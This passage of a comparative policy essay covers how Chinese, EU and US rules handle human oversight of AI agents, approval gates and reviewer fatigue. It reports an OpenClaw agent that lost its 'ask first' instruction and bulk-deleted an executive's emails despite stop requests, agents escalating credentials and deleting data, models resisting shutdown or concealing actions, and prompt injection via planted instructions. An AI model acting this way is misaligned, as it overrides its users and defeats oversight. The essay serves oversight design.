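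Agencies had a year to put minimum practices in place for these uses, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, staff training and human oversight suited to the use. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Limited pilots are exempt under certain conditions, and the memorandum does not cover national security systems.

The condition that the AI's output be a "principal basis" for the decision will be hard to apply to agents. If an agent gathers evidence and drafts a benefits decision that an official signs, the official has formally made the decision. But if the official signs nearly everything, the draft is the principal basis in any ordinary sense. An agency that considered only the signature could exempt its riskiest agents from the safeguards.

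The memorandum doesn't apply to private companies that deploy agents for their own purposes. State laws on frontier AI do regulate private companies, but only those that develop the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers.

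New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow a similar pattern from the start of 2027. New York shortens the reporting period to 72 hours, and Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028.

SB 53 mentions human oversight in its definition of catastrophic risk. The dangers that developers must assess and plan for include a model carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, where this could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The law does not require a bank or a hospital that uses the model to appoint anyone to supervise it.

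Rules for AI developers can sensibly leave human supervision to the organisations that use the agents, such as banks and hospitals, if someone else regulates those organisations. A developer can test whether its model resists shutdown, but only the hospital can make sure that a nurse is on duty. In the US, regulation of the organisations using agents depends on sector regulators and individual states, so it is much patchier than regulation of developers.

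### Three agents in three systems

The table shows whether human oversight is required for three agents in ordinary use, as of December 2026. "Recommended" means that an official text advises some form of human oversight but does not require it.

| Agent | China | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital triage agent | Recommended; sector likely to face filing and testing | Required from 2 December 2027 for emergency triage | Required in federal hospitals; no general federal duty in private ones |
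| Shopping agent | Recommended; mandatory standard in preparation | Unregulated by the AI Act's oversight rules | Unregulated; voluntary guidance only |
| Coding agent | Recommended | Unregulated, unless the employer also uses it for a listed purpose | Unregulated in companies; required in federal agencies if high-impact |

#### The hospital triage agent

An emergency department might use an agent to question arriving patients, read their records and decide who should see a doctor first. In China, healthcare is almost certainly a sensitive sector, so the authorities could restrict the agent's use or require filing and tests. The clearest text on supervision is a draft practice guide from June 2026. Under the draft, doctors must review and confirm AI outputs such as diagnostic recommendations and treatment plans, according to Lexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security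 of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026). Patients would learn how far AI was involved and could refuse it. Despite the word "must", a practice guide is voluntary even in its final form. The health authorities' 2022 rules are firmer and bar AI software from taking the doctor's place, but they cover online consultations, not triage in an emergency department.

Some Chinese doctors already check an agent's work without a specific legal duty to do so. At Beijing Tiantan Hospital, an agent drafts reports on brain CT scans in under a minute, while a doctor needs 15 to 20 minutes to read a scan. The agent saves less time when doctors check its drafts more carefully. CCTV's *智能体多场景“上岗” 激活创新创业新动能* (2026) reports that the hospital handles 400 to 500 of these reports a day and that the drafts are nearly 90% accurate. If that means nearly 90% of drafts have no errors, at least 40 a day need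 correcting. The head of radiology says doctors recheck the drafts and correct omissions and poor descriptions.

The EU gives the most definite answer, since Annex III lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk. Their providers could not easily claim an exemption, because ranking people by their health is a form of profiling. An agent that only directs outpatients to the right department would not fit this entry, but could still be high-risk as a medical device.

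In the US, whether a hospital must provide human oversight of its AI agents depends on who owns it. A veterans' hospital belongs to a federal agency and must provide oversight under M-25-21. A private hospital has no such duty, though other laws may also lead it to provide oversight. Federal law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device only if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates.

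#### The shopping agent

A phone assistant that compares prices, places orders and pays may not be low-risk, although it looks that way under the Implementation Opinions, which promote agents for online shopping and bill payment. The payment step brings it close to finance, a sector that regulators may well treat as sensitive. A popular assistant would also score high on scale under TC260's method.

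Under the industry ministry's November notice on preinstalled agents, phone makers may face stricter rules than users notice. The network-access check does not cover an identical assistant that the user downloads later. The planned mandatory standard should narrow this gap, since it will cover agents offered to the public however they are installed.

Under the EU AI Act, a consumer who uses an agent for private shopping is not a "deployer" and has no oversight duties. The consumer's agent is not high-risk, but a shop's agent that decides whether the customer is creditworthy enough to pay in instalments would be, because Annex III covers credit scoring. In the US, neither M-25-21 nor the state frontier laws require anyone to supervise the purchase, and NIST's guidance is voluntary.

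#### The coding agent

A software company's agent that edits code, runs tests and releases the result to customers counts as office work under the Implementation Opinions. The policy encourages agents that cover the whole process from requirements to testing. Digital Policy Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, records that TC260 issued security guidelines on 1 July 2026 for organisations that deploy or use agents. These guidelines are the closest Chinese guidance for the software company, but they are not binding.

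The low tier looks too lenient for such an agent. In November the China Academy of Industrial Internet listed unauthorised autonomous action among ten risks of agents. People's Daily Online's *手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (2026) quotes the academy's example of an agent that finds and uses more powerful credentials without the user's confirmation, leaves no approval record, and may then delete data. A coding agent has more opportunities to do this than most agents, because programmers often give it access to the systems that store passwords and keys.

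In the EU, the same agent is outside the high-risk category as long as it is only used to write code. If a manager starts using its logs to evaluate the programmers, that use falls under employment, one of the areas in Annex III, and the company may take on a provider's duties. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models apply to the company that developed the underlying model.

Under US law, a private software company can run the agent unattended. If the agent deletes a customer's database by mistake, the developer of its model would normally not have to report this under SB 53, because a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The high-impact rules would usually not apply to a federal agency that uses the agent for routine programming. The agency would have to provide oversight if the agent's output became a principal basis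 for actions that affect public safety, for example if the agent changed the software that controls a dam.

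## Which decisions the user keeps

Item 6 of the Implementation Opinions distinguishes between "decisions reserved exclusively for users, decisions requiring user authorization, and autonomous agent decisions" (Geopolitechs' translation). Users should also have the right to know (知情权) about an agent's autonomous actions and to make the final decision on them, and the agent must not exceed its user's authorisation. These are policy goals that users cannot enforce in court, but they are the most detailed official Chinese statement of what an agent's user should control.

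### Reserved, authorised and autonomous decisions

Item 6 has no examples, but in the train booking, the traveller might keep the decision whether to go to Shanghai, authorise the agent to buy any second-class ticket under 600 yuan, and let it decide which trains to compare first.

The key term is 授权 (authorisation), which matters even for autonomous (自主) decisions, because an agent that compares trains on its own initiative is still working within a task the traveller gave it. The three types of decision differ mostly in when the user decides. Users make reserved decisions personally each time and give permission for authorised ones beforehand. The agent makes autonomous decisions itself, and the user can only overrule them.

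Reserved decisions make sense as a separate category only if users can't delegate them even when they want to. Chinese civil law already has such a category in Article 161 of the Civil Code, which bars people from acting through a representative where the law, an agreement or the nature of the act requires them to act in person. Couples, for example, must apply in person to register a marriage. But few of the tasks people give to agents are so personal. Geopolitechs asks whether agents may pay, delete files, email customers or submit government forms, all of which people have long left to assistants and secretaries. If regulators reserve any of these to the user, people will have less freedom to delegate to software than to another person. That could be sensible for a large transfer to a stranger, where fraud is common and the money is rarely recovered.

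### Who sorts the decisions

Item 6 does not specify who sets these boundaries. Regulators can set some of them, since item 11 lets them decide where agents may operate in sensitive sectors. Providers write the user agreements that item 13 calls for, which set out the rights and responsibilities of both sides. Users can make further choices if the product has suitable settings.

Providers will probably make most of the choices about which decisions stay with the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that an agent's autonomy is a deliberate design decision, separate from its capability. An agent that is able to pay by itself can still be designed to wait for the user's approval, so a provider can't justify automatic payment by the model's capability alone. However, providers want their products to feel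 effortless, and many users never change the default settings. The planned mandatory standard on agent security could correct for this with a short list of decisions that no provider may let an agent make on its own.

Under the industry ministry's November notice on preinstalled agents, app developers also decide whether agents may use their apps, and app stores must get them to declare their choice with an electronic signature. People's Daily Online reports that an agent may not access an app without this consent. If a traveller authorises a phone's agent to book through a particular app, the app's developer can therefore still refuse the agent access.

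A month before the notice, *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* (2026), an opinion piece from the business newspaper Yicai, argued against a general requirement for such "dual authorisation" (双重授权). It reasoned that if a traveller may lawfully press the booking button, it would be odd for the traveller's agent to break the law by pressing it. The piece cites the American case between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, in which an appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent in August 2026. The court reasoned that the user, not the company behind the agent, was accessing Amazon.

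The argument is strong for a single booking but weaker when millions of agents use a service at once, which Yicai's piece accepts is a legitimate worry for platforms. Still, the ministry's rule lets a developer refuse agents for any reason, including to keep out a competitor.

### Consent to a whole class of actions

Item 6 does not specify whether users must authorise each action separately. Signé (2026), of the Brookings Institution, writes in *从管模型到管行为* that very fine-grained authorisation cancels the gain in efficiency, while broad authorisation can let the agent reach its goal in an unexpected way.

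Chinese law gives some support to both approaches. Article 920 of the Civil Code lets a person entrust someone else with one matter, several matters or all of their affairs. The Personal Information Protection Law is stricter about data. It requires informed, voluntary and explicit consent, and fresh consent if a company changes the purpose or method of processing or the type of data. Yicai's piece uses the civil law of agency only as an analogy, because software is not a legal person. It warns that one-off blanket consent (一次性概括授权) may not match what a particular task requires, which would make the scope of consent hard to establish in a dispute.

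A user can reasonably consent in advance to a class of actions if the class has limits that both the user and the software can check. *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网, gives the example of booking a flight to Shanghai next week on a budget of 5,000 yuan. The agent's authorisation would record whom it acts for, how much it may spend and when the permission expires. The traveller can consent without knowing which flight the agent will choose because the budget limits how much a bad choice can cost.

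By contrast, permission to do "whatever the task needs" lets the agent decide how far that permission extends. A coding agent that found a password with broad access could treat deleting customer records as authorised, although the programmer never considered it. The rule against exceeding the user's authorisation has little effect when the limits of that authorisation are unclear.

Money and time are also easier to limit than data or reputation. A budget will not stop a booking agent from giving a traveller's identity number to an unreliable ticket seller, or an office agent from sending a rude email to a client. To prevent this, the user would have to limit who may receive the information or message.

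### What the final say means afterwards

Users benefit most from having the final decision before the agent acts. Afterwards, the benefit depends on whether the action can be undone, which the agent's provider often cannot control. A sent email cannot be reliably recalled. Chinese consumer law lets people return most goods bought online within seven days without giving a reason, so a shopper can usually reverse an agent's mistaken purchase. China's national railway gives a full refund to passengers who cancel at least eight days before departure, but keeps 20% of the fare if they cancel in the last 24 hours.

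The right to know is useful only if the information arrives while the user can still act on it. A traveller who learns of a booking after the train has left can no longer decide anything. A notice that gives the train the agent chose, the reason for the choice, and the deadline for free cancellation would be more useful than a report of every step.

A user who tells an agent to ask for approval can still lose the final say. *当智能体自主行动，信任机制怎么建* (Cui, 2026), a report for Science and Technology Daily, describes a February 2026 case in which a company executive connected the agent OpenClaw to a personal mailbox and told it to ask before deleting or archiving anything. During the long task, the software condensed its record of the conversation to save space and lost the instruction. The agent then began deleting emails in bulk. Several requests to stop had no immediate effect, and the executive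 finally shut down the computer by hand.

The executive had sensibly required authorisation for deleting an email, and the agent had none. But the rule existed only as a sentence in the agent's working memory, and once that sentence disappeared, the agent treated deletion as its own decision. In Cui's report, Fu Shan of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology points to a different problem. Fu says the agent lacked a separate identity, so the system could not tell its actions from the user's, which makes it hard to set separate limits for the agent or roll back what it did. Both problems contributed, but a separate identity would have protected the mailbox only if someone had also attached a deletion limit to that identity.

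The Implementation Opinions partly provide for undoing an agent's actions. Item 2, in Sinocism's bilingual text, promotes tools to detect, intervene in, block and recover from (恢复) an agent's non-compliant behaviour. But a lawful purchase that the user doesn't want may not count as non-compliant. The most sensible reading of the final decision is that users get a chance to refuse before an agent does something irreversible, which requires some form of approval beforehand.

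### When someone else bears the result

"The user" is easy to identify when a traveller's own phone books a ticket, but much harder to identify at work. CBINews's *当智能体自主行动，责任该由谁承担？* (2026), a Chinese IT trade press article, points out that a company's agent may serve a whole team and may keep running long after the employee who set it up has left. The most natural reading is that the company is the user and its staff make the final decision on its behalf. The company then has to name someone who can make that decision after the employee responsible resigns.

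It is even harder to say who the user is when an agent deals with customers. Suppose an airline's agent refuses a passenger's refund request. The passenger is a user in the everyday sense, having typed to the agent, but the airline set the agent's limits and pays for it. They want opposite outcomes, so only one of them can have the final decision. Giving it to the passenger would be absurd, because the passenger could then approve any refund. But if the airline has it, item 6 does nothing for the passenger who has lost money.

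People in the passenger's position, such as borrowers and job applicants, have to rely on an older law.

### Refusing an automated decision in China and the EU

China's Personal Information Protection Law has been in force since November 2021. Under Article 24, if a company or public body uses personal information to make an automated decision with a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person may demand an explanation and may refuse a decision made solely by automated means (仅通过自动化决策的方式). The article also bans unreasonable price discrimination and requires an easy way to refuse personalised marketing. Unlike item 6, Article 24 is binding, and a company can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its previous year's turnover for serious breaches of the law.

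Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a general prohibition, so it applies even if the person doesn't object. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

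The Chinese right looks broader because Article 24 lists no such exceptions. A Chinese bank cannot avoid it by citing a consent box in the loan application. However, the borrower has to know about the automated decision and refuse it, and Article 24 does not set out what happens next. Presumably a person must then decide, but the article mentions no hearing or chance to contest the new decision. For someone who has already been turned down, the GDPR's safeguards are more useful.

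Both laws depend on the word "solely", so it is unclear whether they apply when an employee approves an agent's decision. The Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to an agent that recommends rejecting a borrower, if the bank's staff nearly always follow its recommendations. Article 24 contains no test for how much a person must contribute.

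Neither article helps much when the agent works for the person concerned. If a traveller's agent picks a slow train, few courts would call the inconvenience a major effect on the traveller's rights and interests. Item 6 and Article 24 therefore complement each other, though they can leave a gap when an agent makes a mistake. If a job seeker's own agent sends an application to the wrong employer, the job seeker can cite only the policy.

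### Overseers in the EU and appeals in the US

The EU AI Act gives the deployer's staff the power to overrule a high-risk AI system. Under Article 14(4)(d), the provider must supply the system so that the people overseeing it can decide not to use it in a particular situation, or can disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The authority requirement addresses a weakness in many workplaces, where a junior employee may have the technical means to override a system but not the seniority to use them.

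Under Article 14, however, the overseer may leave a bad decision in place, and the person affected cannot order a reversal. Article 86 of the Act gives that person a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions, and the GDPR lets them contest a decision made solely by automation. An agent's actions can also be hard to reverse. An overseer can easily reverse a recommendation to reject an applicant, but not a rejection letter that the agent has already sent.

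The US memorandum M-25-21 requires agencies to ensure that people affected by decisions made with the help of high-impact AI have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal negative effects, when appropriate. An agency may use its existing appeals process for this. The 2024 memorandum it replaced also required agencies to notify people of adverse decisions that resulted from AI and, where practicable, to let them opt out in favour of a human. M-25-21 has neither requirement. People can still appeal a decision without knowing that an AI system was involved, but they are less likely to identify a mistake.

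| Text | Who holds the right, power or duty | Content | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation Opinions, item 6 | The agent's user | Right to know about autonomous actions and to make the final decision | Policy |
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | The person affected | Explanation, and refusal of solely automated decisions | Binding |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The person affected | Protection from solely automated decisions; human intervention under some exceptions | Binding |
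| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(d) | The deployer's overseer | Power not to use the system, or to disregard or reverse its output | Binding from 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III |
| M-25-21 | The federal agency | Duty to offer human review and appeal | Binding on agencies |

China also has separate guidance for government offices at every level, the Cyberspace Administration's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application*, translated by CSET. The guide encourages offices to use AI models for paperwork, surveillance and forecasting, and warns them not to adopt models carelessly. A person who disputes an official decision would use administrative reconsideration and litigation, which are available whether or not the office used AI.

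For private services in the US, the closest parallel to item 6 is in *Consumer Agency and Control*, a set of voluntary principles for AI financial products from the consumer group Consumer Reports. The principles include a right to understand, oversee and override what AI systems do on a consumer's behalf. This right closely resembles the Chinese final decision, but no US regulator backs it.

Suppose a homeowner applies for a loan to repair flood damage, and the lender's AI agent rejects the application with no human involved. In China, the bank is the agent's user and keeps the final decision under item 6, while the homeowner can ask for an explanation and refuse the automated decision under Article 24. In the EU, the homeowner can ask for a person to intervene and contest the rejection, and from December 2027 the person overseeing the agent for the bank must also be able to reverse it.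 In the US, the homeowner's rights depend on the lender. The Small Business Administration, a federal agency that makes disaster loans to homeowners, would have to offer human review and an appeal. A private bank would have to give its reasons under federal credit law, but M-25-21 would not require it to have a person reconsider the rejection.

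## Human approval before risky actions

An approval gate makes an AI agent wait for a person's consent before it acts. For example, a bank that keeps the final say over its lending agent needs someone to read each rejection before the borrower receives it. Zhu and Lü (2026), of the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda, write in *如何在AI智能体的部署中针对高风险动作设置审批节点* that the companies they advise often promise to keep a human in the loop but struggle to design the gates. The companies have to decide at what point a person steps in, what that person approves and on what information, and how the software enforces the decision.

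### From assessment to retirement

TC260's Security Guidelines for the Deployment and Use of Intelligent Agents are for the organisations that have to make these choices. The committee consulted on them from 31 March to 15 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and issued them on 1 July. The consultation was short, but the guidelines are only a practice guide. *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (MLex, 2026) describes a security assessment before use as a requirement, but the assessment is best read as strong advice.

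The guidelines cover an agent's assessment, deployment, operation and decommissioning, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, a notice from a trade association of US technology companies in China. They address individuals as well as organisations, and build on China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. TC260's secretariat had already described a longer version of this sequence, with more detail on the work at each stage, in *人工智能应用安全指引 总则*, a January 2026 draft practice guide for AI applications of every kind.

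Suppose a travel agency wants an AI agent that answers customers, changes bookings and pays refunds. Under the January draft, the agency would first ask whether the work needs AI. It would then identify the risks, give the application one of five risk grades and name the person with primary responsibility for its safety. Every organisation that builds or runs the agent would also receive a rating for its ability to manage AI safely, and this rating should be at least as high as the application's risk grade. A software supplier that falls short must improve or be replaced. The same rule applies to the travel agency, so a small firm might have to give up an agent with a high risk grade.

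Before deployment, the agency would test the agent. For AI involved in major decisions, testers should check whether they can explain the results and whether the results remain reliable when someone interferes with the input. If the agent narrowly fails, the developers adjust it and test again. If it fails badly, it goes back to the design stage. The agency would then check outside tools for known vulnerabilities and set up filters against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

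Once the agent is running, the agency would monitor its inputs and repeat the safety tests every year. After a serious incident, or a large change in the agent's use, intelligence or scale, the agency has to recheck the whole safety design and return to planning if it no longer works. This suits agents well, because an agent that starts by paying fifty refunds a week may be paying five thousand a week after a year, too many for the same staff to approve.

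At retirement, the agency would tell users, partners and the authorities its plan, and give users time to move to another service. It would then erase the model files and data beyond recovery, except for a minimal archive. With an agent, the agency should also cancel any accounts and payment cards the agent used, because otherwise someone else may use them.

The January draft reserves final control over AI for humans, but no clause in it requires a person to approve an individual action. USITO's short notice on the July guidelines does not specify which actions need confirmation or who may give it. An industry guide from June 2026, written by Xinhuanet (the news agency's website), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and others, is more specific. Cao and Xiang (2026), in *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布*, report that it calls for human review of high-risk operations in general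 and, in financial services, of every operation on funds. The financial rule might not cover the travel agency's refunds, although they also involve customers' money. The guide is voluntary too, and Xinhuanet uses it to promote its own database of trusted news, but the rule on funds is still sensible.

### Gates the agent cannot talk its way past

The simplest way to require approval is to put it in the agent's instructions, for example "ask before paying a refund". Zhu and Lü consider this necessary but insufficient. An agent can lose the instruction during a long task, as OpenClaw did when it began to empty an executive's mailbox. It can also overlook the instruction among web pages, tool results and old conversations, or an attacker can plant a contrary instruction in an email. Even if none of this happens, the agent still has the technical ability to pay the refund without asking.

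The Chinese AI industry alliance AIIA (2026), in its guide to deploying OpenClaw and similar agents, describes the software as having system-level permissions, which let it run commands, open files and operate a browser. If the approval requirement exists only in the agent's instructions, an agent that has misunderstood its task can still do all of these things.

Zhu and Lü therefore want the approval requirement built into the permissions and tools, which would refuse an action by default unless someone has approved it. At the travel agency, the payment system could reject any refund that lacks a code generated through a staff member's login. The agent could prepare the refund and request the code, but could not generate it.

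Framework 3.0 describes cases of models that resisted shutdown or concealed their actions. These cases are another reason for this design, because a company shouldn't rely on such a model to report its own risky actions for approval. TC260 devotes Appendix 2 to managing the risks of agents. Among the agent risks in the main text, excessive authorisation matters most for human approval, because an agent with too much access may never trigger an approval request.

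Some actions need to be blocked outright instead of sent to a person for approval. Zhu and Lü would in principle bar agents from deleting logs, altering audit records or raising their own permissions on their own initiative. Tencent's vice-president Zhu Dianjun told Science and Technology Daily that the company automatically intercepts high-risk operations by its agents. Blocking takes up no one's time, but it also stops the occasional legitimate action, so companies can use it only for actions they rarely need an agent to take.

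Gates also don't determine whether a company should use an agent for a task at all. In March 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued trial measures on ethics reviews of AI. Zhu and Lü suggest that ethics reviewers decide whether a use may go ahead and how much autonomy the agent gets, and that gates then apply those limits to individual actions. The reviewers would receive records of complaints and rejected requests. For example, if staff at a recruitment firm keep overruling the agent's rankings of older applicants, the reviewers should ask whether it should rank applicants at all.

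### Who approves what

Zhu and Lü sort an agent's actions into seven classes by risk, data sensitivity, effect on outsiders and whether the actions can be undone.

| Class of action | Example | When approval comes | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk help | Searching public information | No prior approval; spot checks afterwards | Department using the agent |
| Drafts and internal advice | First draft of a contract | Before formal use | Employee or manager; legal, compliance or management for important texts |
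| Sensitive data | Bulk export of customer records | Before access, export or transfer | Manager responsible for the data; legal, compliance and security staff for the most sensitive |
| Messages, promises and deals with outsiders | Price quotation | Before sending or taking effect | Business manager; legal staff for contracts and compensation |
| Money and assets | Refund | Before execution | Business department, then finance; management above a set amount |
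| Systems and permissions | Change to live software | Before the tool runs or the permission changes | IT and security managers |
| Major effects on individuals | Ranking job applicants | Before advice becomes a decision | For hiring, the HR manager and the department concerned |

The approvers have different jobs because they check different things. A finance officer can see whether a refund exceeds the original fare, while a customer service manager is more likely to know whether the train was cancelled. If the same person did both checks, the second would add little.

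The rule for payments is the strictest. An agent may collect documents, calculate the amount and flag anything unusual, but in principle it should not complete a payment from start to finish. This seems excessive for a 20-yuan refund, since the time two employees spend checking it could cost more than the refund. A company could reasonably let the agent pay small refunds up to a daily limit and keep the two checks for larger ones. The daily limit is important because an attacker may request many small refunds to avoid those checks.

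A company also has to decide who assigns each action to a class. If the agent does it, it could classify an email promising compensation as an ordinary draft. It's safer to base the class on the tool used, so that anything sent through the payment system counts as a payment and anything sent outside the company counts as an external message. This is less precise than judging each action individually, but the agent can't change the class.

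At the Wuzhen conference in November, a Siemens cybersecurity vice-president likewise told Science and Technology Daily that the degree of human supervision and authorisation should vary with a task's risk. Keeping the list of risky actions short is harder, but Zhu and Lü warn that too many approvals lead to alert fatigue and people consenting mechanically.

### Competent overseers in the EU

The EU AI Act focuses more on the person overseeing a system than on the approval step itself. Under Article 14(4)(a), the provider must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables its overseers to properly understand its relevant capacities and limits, monitor its operation, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance. For example, a nurse overseeing a hospital triage agent would need to know if it underestimates pain in patients who describe their symptoms briefly. Without that knowledge, the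 nurse could approve the agent's ranking of patients but couldn't properly judge it.

Under Article 14(4)(b), providers must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. This applies particularly where a system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. A provider could try to meet this modest aim with an on-screen warning, but someone who sees the same warning repeatedly is unlikely to become more careful. Article 14(4) applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so an authority could ask for more than a warning where the stakes are high, but the Act doesn't require providers to show that overseers catch mistakes.

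Under Article 26(2), the deployer must choose competent overseers and give them the necessary support. An employer who assigns oversight to an untrained temporary worker would breach Article 26 even if the software met Article 14.

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires a two-person check for remote biometric identification, such as a system that picks out a wanted person's face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks are important because a second reviewer who sees the first one's approval may simply agree. The EU or a member state can waive the check by law for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate. This exception is large because the police are among the most likely users.

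The two payment checks that Zhu and Lü recommend resemble the EU's two-person check but work differently. In the EU, both people verify the same match, which guards against one person's mistake. Zhu and Lü, both lawyers, advise Chinese businesses to have the business and finance departments each review a payment from their own side, which also makes fraud harder. Their advice remains a recommendation, while the EU's check will be a legal duty from December 2027.

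### Fewer permissions in the allied guidance

The US has no equivalent of Article 14 for private companies. Its closest text on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published on 1 May 2026. The guidance is mainly for agents built on large language models and covers their design, development, deployment and operation. It sorts the risks into five groups: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability.

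The agencies see agents as suited to repetitive, well-defined, low-risk tasks. Zhu and Lü cite the guidance's advice against giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Limiting access complements approval gates and reduces the need for them. If the travel agency's agent can't open passport scans, nobody has to review its requests to send them. The guidance has no legal force, but a Chinese law firm's use of it suggests that advice on agent security already spreads fairly easily between countries.

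### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

A reviewer with the right training and authority can still approve the wrong thing. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. In the main set of 40 images, the researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82% to 46%.

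These radiologists had years of medical training and could see the original image. An employee who approves an agent's refund may see only the agent's summary, which makes a mistake even harder to spot. But the radiologists were judging difficult images, whereas anyone can notice a refund that is ten times the fare. The study is therefore better evidence about approvals that require judgement than about simple checks.

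*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested more directly how people work with agents. Its 248 participants used an agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. Some could edit the agent's plan, and some could step in while the agent carried it out. Involving people in the execution helped when the plan was good and the agent needed help. But participants easily trusted plans that merely looked plausible. An approval step that shows a plausible plan can therefore make a wrong action more convincing.

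The number of requests also matters. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied how 112 primary care clinicians responded to computer reminders. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same patient visit. They tended to dismiss reminders, whereas the danger with agents is that people approve everything, but in both cases the person chooses the answer that lets the work continue.

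Data from the AI company Anthropic on its coding agent, Claude Code, fit this pattern. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. That rate alone is weak evidence, because most requests are probably harmless, but users who approve nearly every request have little reason to read the next one carefully. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%.

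The same experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. This may well be a better use of their attention, except for payments and deletions.

People are more likely to miss a mistake when mistakes are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for objects in cluttered images, much as airport staff check luggage. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. As agents improve and their mistakes become rarer, reviewers may be more likely to miss each one that remains.

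### Four hundred actions a day

If a travel agency's agent took 400 actions a day and a person needed 30 seconds to review each one, reviewing them all would take 3 hours and 20 minutes a day.

| Share reviewed | Actions reviewed | Time for one agent | Time for six agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
| 50% | 200 | 100 minutes | 10 hours |
| 100% | 400 | 200 minutes | 20 hours |

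One employee can review 5% of the actions of six agents and still have most of the day for other work. Reviewing half would take more than a full working day, so the employee would have to rush or the company would have to hire another reviewer. These estimates are optimistic because they allow only thirty seconds per review, which is enough to compare a refund with the original fare but not to read the conditions of the ticket. If a proper review takes three minutes, reviewing even 5% of one agent's actions takes an hour.

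Suppose that four of the 400 actions each day are harmful. If the agency picks 20 actions at random for review, the reviewer will see one harmful action about every five days. If it picks 200 at random, the reviewer will see an average of two a day. But if three of the four harmful actions are among the day's 20 largest refunds, requiring approval for those refunds lets the reviewer see all three in ten minutes. Which actions the reviewer checks therefore matters more than how many. Even if the reviewer checked all 400, about one harmful action would still get through each day at the 30% miss rate from the experiment with rare targets.

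The agency could find its own limit by testing its reviewers. Airport security services do this by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray display and recording how many the staff notice. The travel agency could add a few incorrect test refunds to the queue, which would not pay out any money, and send its staff fewer requests if they begin to miss them.

Neither the EU AI Act nor the US memorandum M-25-21 sets a maximum number of approvals per person or a minimum time per approval. The "necessary support" that Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires for overseers could include enough time and enough colleagues. An overseer who must approve a thousand actions a day would have a good argument that the employer had not provided that support. Under M-25-21, each agency decides how many approvals a person handles.

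The January draft from TC260's secretariat comes closest to a staffing rule. Under the draft, services that can spread public opinion should match the number of monitoring staff to their scale. The secretariat gives no ratio, and the rule is meant to keep unacceptable content off the service, so it would not help the employee who approves refunds. But it ties staff numbers to workload, and TC260 could extend the same principle to approvals of agents' actions.

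## Agent identity, permissions and activity records

Suppose a hotel receives a message cancelling forty rooms that a travel agency had booked. The message may have come from the agency's AI agent, from an employee or from someone who stole the agent's password. To fix this, the agency's supervisor needs to know which agent acted, for whom and with what permission. If the agent was allowed to cancel only one booking at a time, either the software failed or an attacker got in, but if it could cancel anything, the agency made the mistake when it set up the agent.

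Many companies would struggle to tell which agent acted, because their agents use a person's login. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two identity specialists at the US standards institute, describes this as a common pattern that leaves gaps in accountability. If an agent using an employee's login cancelled hotel rooms, the hotel's system would record that the employee did it, and the employee would find it hard to show otherwise. *Back to the Future* says every agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the person or system that operates it. Chinese standards bodies also want agents to have their own identities, but they are building a national system to do this.

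### Seven documents and one hotel booking

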